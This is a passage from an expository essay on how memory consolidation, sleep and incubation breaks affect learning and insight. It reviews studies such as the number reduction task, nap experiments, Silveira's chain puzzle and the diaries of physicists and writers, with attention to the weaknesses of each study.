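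McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information*, conceded that the 1995 paper had not explored the role of consistency. Its new item, the penguin, conflicted with what the network had learned about birds. He therefore trained the old network on two consistent items, a trout that swims like other fish and a cardinal that flies like other birds. It learned both quickly and with little interference, at the same learning rate as before. The small network above behaves similarly. After it has learned about robins, learning that sparrows fly moves its answer for a robin from 1 to 1.25, which is inexact but still means that robins fly. Learning about the penguin had lowered that answer to 0.25.

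So the theory now holds that the neocortex's learning speed depends on what it has already learned, rather than always being slow, and that rapid learning does damage only when new material conflicts with old. The trout was about as easy a case as possible, though, because McClelland gave it the same properties as the salmon, which the network had already learned. Most new facts fit with existing knowledge in some ways and not in others.

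McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, mathematically analyzed these mixed cases in a simpler type of network. Such a network learns dimensions that correspond to branches in a tree of knowledge, such as plant versus animal or bird versus fish. It can learn the aspects of a new item that lie along known dimensions quickly, without mixing in old items. An aspect that needs a new dimension requires gradual training in which the new item is mixed with old ones. This training only has to include old items that resemble the new one, so if the new item resembles only the birds, reviewing the birds is enough.

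### Selective replay

Kumaran and colleagues propose that the hippocampus replays surprising, rewarding or frightening experiences more often than others, so the neocortex learns from a sample that reflects how much events matter to the animal as well as how common they are. They imagine a child who has met many friendly dogs and then meets a vicious one. If the hippocampus replayed experiences only as often as they occurred, that one encounter would have little influence on the neocortex.

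The evidence that replay favours rewarding events comes from rodents, whose replays favour paths through places where they found food. The idea that replay also favours frightening and surprising events is more speculative. If it does, this might explain how one anomalous measurement could change a scientist's view of a thousand ordinary ones. Replay could also go wrong in this way, and Kumaran and colleagues mention post-traumatic stress disorder, in which runaway replay may cause a single terrible event to dominate.

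### Do detailed memories ever leave the hippocampus?

In the main rival, multiple trace theory, detailed memories never become independent of the hippocampus. As *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* summarises it, the hippocampus stores a memory again each time a person recalls it, so one event comes to have several traces. Old memories would then survive partial damage to the hippocampus better simply because they have more traces. General knowledge could still build up in the neocortex, but a person would always need the hippocampus to remember a particular afternoon in detail.

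Both theories predict that the gist of old experience survives hippocampal damage. They disagree about whether the details also survive, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kumaran and colleagues, who defend the two-system theory, accept some evidence that memory for the specific details of an event can keep depending on the hippocampus and its surroundings for as long as the details last. After losing about 90% of the hippocampus, however, the Edinburgh rats could still find places they had learned in one trial, which is evidence against multiple trace theory. Tse and colleagues compare them to E.P., a patient with severe amnesia who knew his way around the town where he had lived long before. A defender of multiple trace theory can reply that knowing a familiar street plan, or one more place on a well-known map, is closer to general knowledge than to memory of a particular event. They can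 also point out that rats without a hippocampus fail to find a hidden platform in a water maze, however long ago they learned where it was.

Computer models do not settle the question. *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems* accounts for some of the evidence for the rival theory while keeping the idea that memories move to the neocortex. The model in *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* can produce either outcome, depending on how well the transfer works.

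This matters little for a healthy researcher, whose hippocampus works either way. Under both theories, a researcher can remember the general lessons of old work after forgetting its details.

### Facts and frameworks

The theory suggests that a researcher can absorb a new result within days if it fits what they already know, but needs much longer to absorb a new framework. An algebraist who learns that one more group has a familiar property can fit that fact into what they already know. If the same person begins to study groups through geometry, they have to revise how dozens of known examples relate to one another. This is an inference from studies of brain damage, rats and small simulated networks, none of which followed anyone learning a scientific theory.

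Some evidence from healthy people supports this too. John Bransford and Marcia Johnson showed in 1972 that people remember an obscure prose passage much better if they know beforehand what it is about. People who practise the same material over and over also learn it faster at first than those who alternate it with other material, but do worse on a later test. But researchers have had trouble showing that the human neocortex can learn quickly by itself. In some studies, patients with extensive hippocampal damage saw an unfamiliar animal beside a familiar one, answered a question about "the numbat", and still knew the name when tested later. Other researchers have found this result hard to replicate.

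If the inference holds, someone learning a new framework should keep going back to the most closely related old problems until the new ideas are secure. The rats needed about a month to learn where six flavours were, but nobody has measured how long the process takes for a scientific framework.

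## Sleep, consolidation and insight

Researchers sleep between most work sessions on a long project. Some people claim that sleep strengthens the day's memories and fits them into older knowledge, and some that it helps people solve problems they couldn't solve the day before. These claims are separate, because a researcher could wake with a firmer memory of why a proof failed and still have no idea how to repair it. The evidence about memory is much better than the evidence about solving problems.

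### Slow oscillations, spindles and ripples

Sleepers alternate between rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when dreams are most vivid, and non-REM sleep. Non-REM sleep has three stages: N1 (the drowsy transition from waking), N2 (deeper) and slow-wave sleep (the deepest). Memory researchers have concentrated on non-REM sleep because three of its electrical rhythms could organise the replay through which the hippocampus may train the neocortex.

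The slowest of these rhythms, the slow oscillation, has at most about four cycles a second. In each cycle, neurons across the neocortex move from an up-state, in which they fire readily, to a down-state, in which they almost stop firing. Spindles are short bursts of 8 to 16 cycles a second that arise between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure in the middle of the brain which relays signals. Ripples are bursts of 80 to 300 cycles a second in the hippocampus, and replay happens during them.

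According to the active systems theory of consolidation, these rhythms fit inside one another. The up-state of a slow oscillation sets off a spindle in the thalamus, the spindle spreads back over the neocortex, and hippocampal ripples fall into the spindle's troughs. A replayed piece of experience then reaches the neocortex when its neurons are most excitable. Spindles near the peak of the up-state also come with a surge of calcium in cortical neurons, which helps their synapses change in response to the replay.

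Researchers can measure slow oscillations and spindles from the scalp, but *Functional differences in cerebral activation between slow wave-coupled and uncoupled sleep spindles* points out that recording ripples requires electrodes inside the head. The direct human evidence therefore comes from patients who have such electrodes for medical reasons. In *Sleep spindles mediate hippocampal-neocortical coupling during long-duration ripples*, Ngo, Fell and Staresina (2020) analysed the sleep of epilepsy patients awaiting surgery and found that spindle activity rose in both the hippocampus and the neocortex around individual ripples.

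Other researchers have changed the timing experimentally. In *Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans* (2023), electrical stimulation in step with the sleeper's slow waves tightened the coupling between ripples and slow waves in the neocortex, while stimulation at mixed times did not. The review *High-frequency oscillations and sleep spindles in epilepsy* (2026) adds that the synchronised stimulation improved people's recognition memory. It also describes an experiment in mice in which inducing spindles during up-states improved consolidation. So the timing seems to be a cause of better memory and not just a sign of it.

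### How much sleep helps memory

Many experiments have found that people remember new material better after sleeping than after the same time awake. This finding alone doesn't show that sleep strengthens memory, because people who stay awake take in other things that may interfere with what they have just learned.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by cueing particular memories during sleep. In *Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving*, Sanders, Osburn, Paller and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier study in which people learned the locations of a set of objects, each paired with its own sound. The experimenters quietly played half of the sounds during slow-wave sleep. After waking, people placed the cued objects more accurately than the others. Each person's cued and uncued memories had gone through the same period of sleep, so protection from interference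 cannot explain the difference.

Evidence also suggests that sleep changes what people remember. The review *Sleep smart* (2015) describes experiments in which people studied lists of related words, such as "thread", "pin" and "sewing", that left out a closely related word, such as "needle". People who slept before the test were more likely to falsely remember seeing the missing word. This fits the idea that sleep extracts the gist of an experience, and it shows that the gist can include a false detail. A researcher might likewise wake up sure of having checked a case after checking only similar ones the day before.

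If the coupling of slow oscillations and spindles consolidates memories, people with better coupling should remember more in the morning. *Bayesian meta-analysis reveals the mechanistic role of slow oscillation-spindle coupling* (Ng, Noh and Spencer, 2025) pooled 297 estimates of this relationship from 23 studies. The correlation with memory was 0.07 for the timing of spindles within the slow oscillation and 0.08 for the consistency of that timing. The percentage of spindles that coincided with a slow oscillation had no clear relationship with memory.

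The paper describes the evidence for the first two correlations as very strong, meaning they are very likely above zero, but the correlations are tiny. Squaring 0.08 gives 0.0064, so differences in the consistency of coupling account for about 0.6% of the differences in how much people retained. Recordings from the front of the head gave a somewhat higher correlation for timing, 0.12, which still accounts for only 1.4%. The correlation for timing fell by about 0.06 with every ten years of age.

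Even these numbers may be unreliable, partly because the studies were small, with an average of 32 participants. According to Ng and colleagues, most studies reported results selectively, favouring the electrodes, memory tasks or measures that gave significant results, and fewer than half corrected for running many tests. Some studies scored memory by subtracting the evening's score from the morning's and others by dividing one by the other, and in extreme cases this choice could reverse the direction of the result. Ng and colleagues asked for the unreported results and included them, which should have removed some of the bias.

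However, a small correlation among people who all slept doesn't show that sleep matters little for memory. Differences in heart rate among healthy people may hardly predict how fast they walk, but none of them could walk without a heartbeat. The meta-analysis gives good reason to doubt that a night's brain waves could predict how well a researcher remembers something the next day, but it doesn't estimate how staying up all night would affect that memory.

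### The number reduction task

Otto Loewi, who won a Nobel Prize for work on how nerves signal with chemicals, said that he woke up with the idea for the decisive experiment. Stories like this are hard to evaluate because nobody records the mornings when a scientist wakes up without an idea. To study this in a laboratory, psychologists need a task in which they can identify the moment of insight, when a person suddenly discovers the solution.

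The most influential one is the number reduction task. A person sees eight digits, each a 1, 4 or 9, and reduces them to a single digit using two rules. If two digits are the same, the response is that digit. If they differ, the response is the third one, so 1 and 4 give 9. The person applies the rules to the first two digits, then to the response and the next digit, and so on to the end of the string. For the string 1 9 1 4 9 4 9 4, the steps are as follows.

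| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits compared | 1, 9 | 4, 1 | 9, 4 | 1, 9 | 4, 4 | 4, 9 | 1, 4 |
| Response | 4 | **9** | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | **9** |

The answer is 9. The experimenters don't mention that the last three responses always mirror the three before them, so the second response is always the final answer. A person who notices this can stop after two steps, and the time per string drops abruptly.

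Ullrich Wagner and colleagues used this task in 2004. Their participants worked through 90 strings and came back eight hours later for 300 more. Of the 22 who slept in between, 13 found the hidden rule, compared with five of 22 after a night awake and five of 22 after a day awake. Because the two waking groups did equally well, tiredness or the time of day probably doesn't explain the difference. Two further groups did the task without earlier practice, one after a night's sleep and one after a day awake, and a quarter of each found the rule. Sleep therefore helped only people who had already worked on the task, which suggests that it acted on their memory of the task and did not simply make them sharper.

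The result has not held up very well. In *Insights into sleep's role for insight*, a review of the group's studies, Verleger, Rose and colleagues (2013) put the share of people who find the rule without sleep at about 20%. In *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection* (2023), 18% of people (four of them) found the rule after an ordinary night, and nobody found it after staying awake, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also came from a low rate among the people who stayed awake, since 18% is no better than Wagner's participants managed without sleep. In *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018) note that Wagner's group did not reproduce its high rate in another study, and that a different team found a benefit in young people but none in older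 ones.

### Matchsticks and magic tricks

Schönauer and colleagues used problems that people get wrong because they make a false assumption. In one, people had to correct the matchstick equation VIII = VI − II by moving a single match. Most people try to change the numerals, but the solution is to move a match from the equals sign to the minus sign, giving VIII − VI = II. Other problems included joining nine dots in a square with four straight lines, which have to run outside the square, and working out how a magician had done ten tricks. Solving such problems requires representational change, which means seeing a problem in different terms so that other moves become possible.

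The experiment randomly assigned 77 people to four groups. Two groups had a three-hour break between their first and second attempts, during which one napped and the other stayed awake. The other two napped or stayed awake before making both attempts in a row. Participants made their attempts alone in the room, because an experimenter who knows the answer can accidentally give it away. After the break, the nappers worked out another 1.35 tricks on average, and those who had stayed awake another 1.42. Sleep made no significant difference to the matchsticks, dots or coins either, or to how often a solution came suddenly.

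With 77 people, the experiment would probably have detected a medium-sized benefit of sleep. But it had only a 14% chance of detecting a benefit that explained 1% of the differences between people. Schönauer and colleagues calculate that detecting one that small would take more than 750 participants. So the result rules out an effect like the one the 2004 experiment seemed to show, at least for a nap and these problems, but sleep could still have a small benefit.

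Svenja Brodt and colleagues used the same design in 2018 with 62 people. A break helped them solve riddles, but sleeping during the break was no better than staying awake. In *Ill-Defined Problem Solving Does Not Benefit From Daytime Napping* (2020), a nap did not help people solve problems without a clearly specified goal, which are perhaps closer to research than matchstick problems are. In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments* (2025), Löwe, Petzka and colleagues also cite a 2021 article by Maren Cordi and Björn Rasch, on how robust sleep's benefits for memory are, as evidence against a special benefit for insight.

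*After Being Challenged by a Video Game Problem, Sleep Increases the Chance to Solve It* (2014) does report a positive result with this kind of problem. People played a logical game until they got stuck on a level, and those who then napped were more likely to get past it. Schönauer and colleagues object that the paper does not show how the groups performed before the break, so the nappers may have been better players from the start.

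These findings may conflict because the tasks make different demands on memory. In the number reduction task, every string contains the hidden rule, and participants have encountered it 90 times before they sleep. If consolidation is a process in which the neocortex gradually learns what many experiences share, it should be well suited to finding such a rule. The nine-dot problem has no repeated pattern. The solver has one experience of it, organised around a wrong assumption, and strengthening that memory might make the assumption harder to drop. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and the hidden-rule findings are themselves shaky.

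### Two nap experiments that disagree

The results could also be mixed because only some stages of sleep help. Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, tested an idea from Thomas Edison, who is said to have napped holding metal balls so that the noise of their falling would wake him as he dozed off. They gave 103 people 60 strings of the number reduction task, then had them rest for 20 minutes in a dark room, each holding a plastic bottle. They excluded 16 people who had already found the rule before the rest. Most of the others stayed awake, some reached N1 and a few reached N2.

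Löwe and colleagues tried to confirm the result with another task, and registered their predictions in advance. Ninety people saw clouds of orange or purple dots and learned by trial and error which of two buttons to press. At first only the direction in which the dots moved predicted the correct button. In the hardest trials 5% of the dots moved together, so people did little better than chance. After 350 trials the colour began to predict the correct button too, though nobody told the participants. Those who noticed the link suddenly became accurate, even on the hardest trials. The nap came 50 trials after the change. After exclusions, including 15 people who had noticed the link before the nap, 68 participants remained.

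| Deepest stage reached | Found the rule in Lacaux and colleagues' task | Found the rule in Löwe and colleagues' task |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed awake | 15 of 49 (31%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| N1 | 20 of 24 (83%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| N2 | 2 of 14 (14%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The results for N2 conflict sharply. Löwe and colleagues had predicted that N1 would help and N2 would not, but neither prediction held. Their finding that N2 sleepers did better than people who stayed awake came from an exploratory test, with a *p*-value of 0.038. If one fewer person in the N2 group had found the rule, the *p*-value would have been about 0.09. The difference between N2 and N1 was not significant.

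Differences between the tasks might explain some of the conflict. Lacaux's participants were told the ordinary rules, and the hidden rule was there from the start. Löwe's participants had to learn the ordinary rule from feedback and then give it up for a new one. Löwe and colleagues mention these differences but say it is unclear why the results diverge.

A more basic problem is that both experiments grouped participants by whether and how deeply they happened to sleep, rather than assigning them at random. Someone who reaches N2 within 20 minutes, in a chair and holding a bottle, may be more tired or more relaxed than someone who lies awake, and either could affect insight. Lacaux and colleagues checked that their groups were alike in initial performance, alertness and motivation. They also found that only three of the 16 people who had solved the task early went on to sleep in N1 alone,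 so good solvers do not seem especially prone to N1. These checks help, but it would be better to wake some people at random when they reach N1 and let the rest sleep on.

In both number reduction experiments, people who slept did not wake up knowing the rule. Lacaux's solvers needed 94 more strings on average to find it, whether or not they had slept, and Wagner's sleepers needed about 135. Löwe and colleagues argue that if replay had assembled the rule during sleep, people should have known it on waking. They suggest that sleep may instead weaken synapses in general, which would weaken the old strategy and make a new one easier to notice. They call this speculative. If it is right, a person would have to return to the problem after sleeping to benefit.

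### Cueing unsolved problems

The experiment by Sanders and colleagues deals with the self-sorting problem better than the nap studies do. On each of two evenings, 57 people tried puzzles, each with its own looping sound, until they had failed to solve six. They then learned which sound belonged to which puzzle and went home with a device that monitored their sleep. When it detected slow-wave sleep, it quietly played the sounds for three of the six puzzles. An algorithm chose the three, and neither the participant nor the experimenter knew which they were.

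In the mornings people solved 31.7% of the cued puzzles and 20.5% of the uncued ones. Each person had six of each kind over the two nights, so that is nearly two solutions compared with a little over one. The sounds contained no hints, so they must have worked by changing how the sleeping brain processed the puzzles. The solutions were again spread evenly over the four minutes people had for each puzzle.

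The study had no group that stayed awake, so it can't show that sleep is better than waking for solving puzzles. The sounds may also have drawn replay away from the uncued puzzles, in which case part of the gap would come from people doing worse on those puzzles rather than better on the cued ones. People did not remember significantly more details of the cued puzzles, which counts against the idea that better memory led to the solutions, though the memory test was crude. Sanders and colleagues did not preregister the study.

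*Sleep Facilitates Problem Solving With No Additional Gain Through Targeted Memory Reactivation* (Beijamini, Valentin and colleagues, 2021) later found that sleep helped people solve a problem from a video game, but cueing the problem during sleep added no further benefit. The two experiments used different problems, so they don't contradict each other outright, but the evidence that cueing helps now comes mainly from one study.

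REM sleep and dreams are more popularly associated with creativity than slow-wave sleep is. *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* (2026) mapped how people connected the ideas in a riddle before and after a 90-minute break. Compared with people who stayed awake, those who had REM sleep linked more distant ideas, and their strong associations that were irrelevant to the solution weakened. They were no more likely to solve the riddle, even though both changes would seem to help someone who is stuck. These changes in association may be necessary for representational change, but they were not enough here.

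Much of the evidence on dreams themselves is correlational. The review *Creativity* (2014) describes a study by Deirdre Barrett in which students tried for a week to dream about a homework question or another problem of their own. Half of them did, and a quarter reported a dream that contained an answer. That figure alone doesn't show how many would have found an answer that week anyway. People who dream about a problem may also be those who care most about it or have worked on it hardest. *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance* (2023) therefore argues that researchers need to assign people to groups at random and vary what each group dreams about. The benefit in its title is to creative performance, which is different from finding the one correct answer to a hard problem.

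### What a researcher can expect from a night's sleep

A mathematician who stops work on Monday evening will probably recall the day's results better on Tuesday after sleeping than after a night awake. The general lesson of those results may also be clearer, though an exact calculation is safer on paper. There is no good reason to expect sleep to supply a missing lemma. It may be somewhat more likely to help if the answer is a regularity in cases the mathematician has already worked through many times, such as a pattern in a long table of examples. If the obstacle is a wrong assumption, the evidence gives little reason to think that a night's sleep will help more than the same amount of time spent on something else.

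All of this evidence comes from studies in which people had known a puzzle for minutes or hours, tried it again after one night or less, and were working towards a solution the experimenter already knew. No trial has tested the effect of sleep on a problem lasting years. Ten years contain more than 3,600 nights, and a benefit too small for a study of 77 people to detect could add up over that time. Or the benefit could stop after the first few nights. Comparing researchers who sleep well with those who sleep badly would not settle the question, since being stuck on a problem may keep people awake.

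## Incubation and changes of representation

In several of the nap experiments, sleeping during a break from a problem worked no better than staying awake, but the break itself may still help. Incubation is psychologists' term for a period when someone sets a problem aside before trying again. Most of the famous stories about it involve people who were awake and busy with something else.

### Poincaré's omnibus

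The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the most influential account of incubation in *L’Invention Mathématique*, an essay on how he discovered what he called Fuchsian functions around 1880. These functions repeat under certain transformations of the variable, much as a sine repeats with every full turn of the angle.

For two weeks Poincaré sat down every day for an hour or two and tried to prove that the functions he later called Fuchsian could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and by morning had established that a class of them did exist. He then left on a geological excursion. As he put his foot on the step of an omnibus in Coutances, it struck him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He carried on with a conversation and checked the idea when he got home. Later, disgusted at his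 lack of progress on a question in arithmetic, he went to the seaside, and on a walk there he realized that this question was also linked to non-Euclidean geometry. The solution to the last big difficulty came to him in the street during his military service.

Poincaré took these moments as signs of long unconscious work, which he thought was fruitful only if conscious work came before and after it. The ideas came after days of effort that seemed wasted, and he then had to verify them and work out their consequences. Some ideas that had felt certain turned out to be false, especially those that came to him while he was half asleep in bed.

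The psychologist Graham Wallas drew on this account in 1926 when he divided creative thinking into preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard described similar stages in 1945.

The essay also bears on working memory. Poincaré could not add without making mistakes, and he thought he would make a poor chess player because he would see that a move was dangerous, consider others, and then play the dangerous one after all. He believed his memory did not fail him in a long proof because he could see the order of the whole argument, so each step fell into place. This resembles a retrieval structure, with the argument itself supplying the cues.

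### Why such recollections are weak evidence

Poincaré published his account 28 years after the events. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, finds this odd, since Poincaré was still an active mathematician and could have described something more recent. Other famous stories are even less reliable, since Coleridge did not compose *Kubla Khan* in a dream and Kekulé did not discover the benzene ring in one.

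Poincaré's story has some independent support. Walter (2017), in *Henri Poincaré’s life, science, and life in science*, reports that the biographer Jeremy Gray compared the story's episodes with what Poincaré wrote at the time, including letters to two other mathematicians. But the letters can't show whether Poincaré had been thinking about Fuchsian functions on the way to the omnibus.

People may also forget that they were thinking. Kaplan and Davidson (1989), in *Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects*, cite the scientist J. E. Teeple, who had an idea while reading a detective story in a railway sleeping car. He worked out that he had been looking at the same page for nearly three quarters of an hour without seeing it. Had he not checked, he might have credited his unconscious with the idea. Kaplan and Davidson add that a bad day followed by a good one will look like incubation.

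### The chain puzzle

In the usual laboratory experiment, two groups work on a problem for the same total time, but one group takes a break in the middle. In 1971, Silveira used a puzzle in which a man has four chains of three links each and wants to join them into one closed loop for 15 cents. Opening a link costs 2 cents and closing one costs 3.

Most people see four pieces to arrange in a circle. That takes four joins, and each join means opening and closing a link, which costs 5 cents, for a total of 20 cents. Fifteen cents pays for only three joins, so the solver is stuck. Working more carefully won't help, because four pieces can't form a loop with three joins.

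The mistake is to assume that each chain has to stay whole. If the man takes one chain apart, he has three loose links and three chains. Each loose link joins two chains, so the three joins cost 15 cents. The arithmetic is easy after a representational change, in which the solver stops seeing one of the chains as a piece of the loop and starts seeing it as a supply of links.

In Silveira's second experiment, one group worked on the puzzle for 13 minutes, left for three and a half hours, and then worked for another 22 minutes. In that group, 81% solved it, compared with 38% of those who worked for 35 minutes without a break. In her first experiment, 61% of all those who took a break solved it, compared with 47% of those who worked straight through, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. Breaks after only three minutes of work did not help, perhaps because people had not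 had time to get stuck.

The idea Poincaré had as he stepped onto the omnibus was also a change of representation. Once he could treat his transformations as movements in a geometry, he could study the functions using what mathematicians already knew about that geometry.

### How much a break helps

Silveira's second result is unusually large. Sio and Ormerod, in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), pooled 117 studies and found that people who took a break scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations higher than those who didn't. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a break does better than about 61% of those without one. The effect was larger after longer preparation. It was also larger for divergent tasks, where people produce many ideas, such as uses for a brick, than for puzzles with one answer. A break may therefore help a mathematician who wants new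 ways to attack a conjecture more than one who needs a particular missing lemma.

Individual experiments have been less consistent than the average suggests. Dodds, Ward and Smith, in *A Review of Experimental Research on Incubation in Problem Solving and Creativity*, counted 39 experiments since 1938. Breaks helped in 26, failed to help in 10, and helped only some groups of people in 3. One of the 10 experiments that found no benefit used a task closer to research than most. Olton gave chess players a hard chess problem, because they would care about solving it, and told some of them to take a two-hour break at a time they chose. Half the players solved it, whether or not they took a break.

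Replication results have also been mixed. Silveira could not reproduce an earlier result by Fulgosi and Guilford, who then found a similar effect again. Olton could not reproduce Silveira's result. Kaplan and Davidson think more failures probably went unpublished. If so, the true average effect is probably below 0.29, though a small benefit is still more likely than none.

### Rival explanations

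A break might help for several reasons. Wrong approaches may fade from memory, or simply turning away from the problem and back may let people see it afresh. The mind may keep working on the problem unconsciously. People may also secretly think about it during the break, come across a useful cue by chance, or just be less tired afterwards.

One way to separate these is to put the break before the work. The experimenter explains the problem, then immediately gives people something else to do before letting them start, so they have no chance to get stuck or tired before the break.

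| Explanation | Does a break before any work help? | What should fill the break? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approaches fade | No | A similar task, which speeds up forgetting |
| Fresh look | No | Anything |
| Unconscious work | Yes | A task that uses different mental resources |
| Secret conscious work | Yes | An easy task, which people then do worse than usual |
| Chance cues | Only if a cue turns up | Something that contains a cue |
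| Rest | No | Rest, or something easy |

Gilhooly and his colleagues ran this test by asking people for unusual uses for everyday objects. An immediate break helped, and it helped more than a break in the middle. They also varied the task that filled an immediate break. Mentally rotating shapes helped more when people then had to produce ideas in words, while solving anagrams helped more when they had to combine shapes. This would make sense if unconscious work needs resources that a similar task would take up.

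To check whether people secretly kept working on the problem during a break, the researchers compared their scores on the filler task with those of people who did only that task. Thinking about uses for a brick should have lowered their anagram scores. The scores were no lower, and in a later experiment people who did mental rotation during a break did better than those who did it on its own.

Gilhooly concludes that unconscious work best explains why immediate breaks help. That is reasonable for this kind of task, but the results with different filler tasks support it less than they seem to. Solving anagrams may have tired people's verbal abilities just before they needed them. This would explain why the filler tasks gave different results, but not why taking a break helped at all.

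### Forgetting the wrong idea

A researcher who has spent months on a problem has had plenty of time to get stuck, so experiments on stuck people are more relevant. In 1991, Smith and Blankenship deliberately got people stuck on word puzzles by showing them a misleading clue with each one. The solver had to find one word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cake", "blue" and "cottage". Dodds and colleagues report that a five-minute break helped these people on their second attempt, but did not help people who had seen no misleading clue. In related experiments with picture puzzles, people who had taken a break also remembered the misleading clue less well.

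This is good evidence that a break can help by weakening a wrong idea, and restarting an AI instance with an empty context might have a similar effect. But a break doesn't reliably make people forget the wrong idea. When Dominowski and Jenrick asked people to build a hat rack from two boards and a clamp, 73% went back to their earlier approach after a three-minute break.

Forgetting may not always be necessary for a break to help. Segal let people work on a geometry puzzle until they felt stuck, then gave them either 4 or 12 minutes with a crossword or a newspaper. The break helped, but neither its length nor its content made a difference. Segal concluded that turning attention away from the problem was enough. If forgetting were responsible, the longer break should have helped more, although 4 and 12 minutes may be too close together to show a difference.

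Rest alone does not explain the pooled results very well. In Sio and Ormerod's analysis, an easy task during the break helped more than doing nothing, even though doing nothing should have been at least as restful.

### What unconscious work could be

Gilhooly borrows an illustration of the strongest version of unconscious work. A man spends his working day searching systematically for the solution to a very long anagram and goes home without finding it. A colleague on the night shift continues the search from where he stopped and phones him with the answer. If the unconscious worked like this, a researcher could leave a proof half finished, take a holiday, and have the rest worked out unconsciously.

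Gilhooly thinks this is very unlikely. Multiplying 364 by 279 in one's head requires holding the numbers, the intermediate results and the next step in working memory, and on the standard view people are conscious of what is in working memory. Some experiments suggest that people can do simple sums unconsciously, but those sums don't require a long series of exact intermediate results. Poincaré had also written that unconscious work never gave him the result of a long calculation.

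A more modest proposal is that activation spreads among associated ideas in long-term memory. Poincaré compared ideas to atoms with hooks. Conscious work sets some of them moving, they keep colliding after it stops, and occasionally two hook together. He suggested that a mathematician's sense of beauty selected the useful combinations, which is why the countless useless ones did not reach his consciousness. Gilhooly suggests instead that the unsolved goal stays slightly active, and that when a relevant combination appears, the two strengthen each other until both become conscious. This explanation would work in any field, but it is still a hypothesis, and Gilhooly says it fits small tasks, such as listing uses for an object, better than large real-life problems.

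On either account, the break can supply a connection, such as "these are the transformations of non-Euclidean geometry", but the researcher still has to prove it.

### Cues and mind wandering

A useful cue can also come from outside, as in the legend of Archimedes, who supposedly worked out how to measure a crown's volume when he saw his bathwater rise. In 1969 Dreistadt asked people to divide an oddly shaped piece of land into four equal parts and hung pictures of similar shapes on the walls. People who saw the pictures did better, though most had little or no idea that the pictures had helped. Olton and Johnson could not reproduce this result. Other experiments have found that hints help. In one by Mednick and colleagues, hints helped people solve word puzzles, but a 24-hour delay made no difference.

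Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2012), in *Inspired by Distraction*, proposed that mind wandering makes some breaks productive. They asked people for unusual uses of everyday objects, then gave them either an easy task, a demanding task, a rest or no break. Those who did the easy task, which leaves more room for the mind to wander, improved most on the objects they had already seen. How often they had thought about the objects during the break was unrelated to their later performance.

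Some later studies found a link between mind wandering and creativity, while others failed to replicate the original result (Medical Xpress, 2022). The philosopher Zachary Irving suspects that these studies were not really measuring mind wandering. He may be right, but the original result still needs a successful replication with a better measure. Earlier experiments offer little support for it, since Dodds and colleagues found no clear pattern as to which activities made a break useful.

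### The diaries of physicists and writers

*When the Muses Strike* (Gable, Hopper and Schooler, 2019) reports two studies of physicists and professional writers. In the first, 45 physicists and 53 writers filled in a survey every night for two weeks, describing their most important creative idea of the day and what they had been doing and thinking about when it came. The second followed 27 physicists and 60 writers for one week. An idea counted as arising during mind wandering only if the person had been doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something other than the problem.

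In the first study, 19.9% of ideas met that definition, and in the second, 19.2% did. The share was lower among physicists. Only 18.8% of their ideas in the first study and 12.3% in the second came while they were doing something unrelated to work, so at most those shares came from mind wandering. More than three quarters of their ideas came while they were absorbed in the problem.

The diaries did not record how much time people spent mind wandering, so they do not show that it is an efficient way to have ideas. If a third of people's waking hours fitted the definition, the share of ideas they had while mind wandering, a fifth, would be smaller than the share of time they spent on it.

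Ideas about problems at an impasse came during mind wandering more often than ideas about problems that were going steadily (26.2% versus 13.9% in the first study, and 19.7% versus 9.2% in the second). This fits Poincaré's account, but people may also put a problem aside when they are stuck, which makes them more likely to be away from their desks when any later idea comes. Only 14% to 18% of all the ideas were about problems at an impasse.

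Gable and colleagues sent people the descriptions of their ideas to rate again, six months later in the first study and three months later in the second. Ideas from mind wandering held up as well as the others, but ideas that had felt like an "aha" moment did not. On the evening the "aha" ideas occurred, people rated them more important than other ideas, by about 1.0 points on a seven-point scale in the first study and 0.7 in the second. By the follow-up, their ratings had fallen by about three quarters of a point more than those of other ideas, so most or all of the advantage was gone. This is a reason for researchers to check a sudden idea, as Poincaré did, before building six months of work on it.

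### From minutes to months

Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, but in Patrick's 1938 experiment, people had two to three weeks to propose a way of studying the effects of heredity and environment. A group of scientists rated their proposals higher than those of people who did the task in one sitting. Nobody had told the people given weeks to stop thinking about the task, though, so they may simply have worked on it longer.

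Kaplan and Davidson looked for a rule for how long a break should be. In experiments where a break alone had helped, it was mostly 6 to 16 times as long as the work before it. This ratio comes from a handful of short experiments and is no guide to planning research. For someone who has spent six months on a conjecture, it would mean a break of three to eight years.

Long breaks also differ in kind from short ones. A mathematician who returns to a problem after a year has learned other techniques, read new papers and talked to people, and any of these may supply the missing idea. Kaplan and Davidson point out that some discoveries that seem to have incubated for years may have needed only this extra experience. Chance cues are also far more likely in a year than in a twenty-minute experiment. Gilhooly could test for secret conscious work over a few minutes of anagrams, but it is almost impossible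 to rule out over a year, when people can think about the problem while commuting or washing up.

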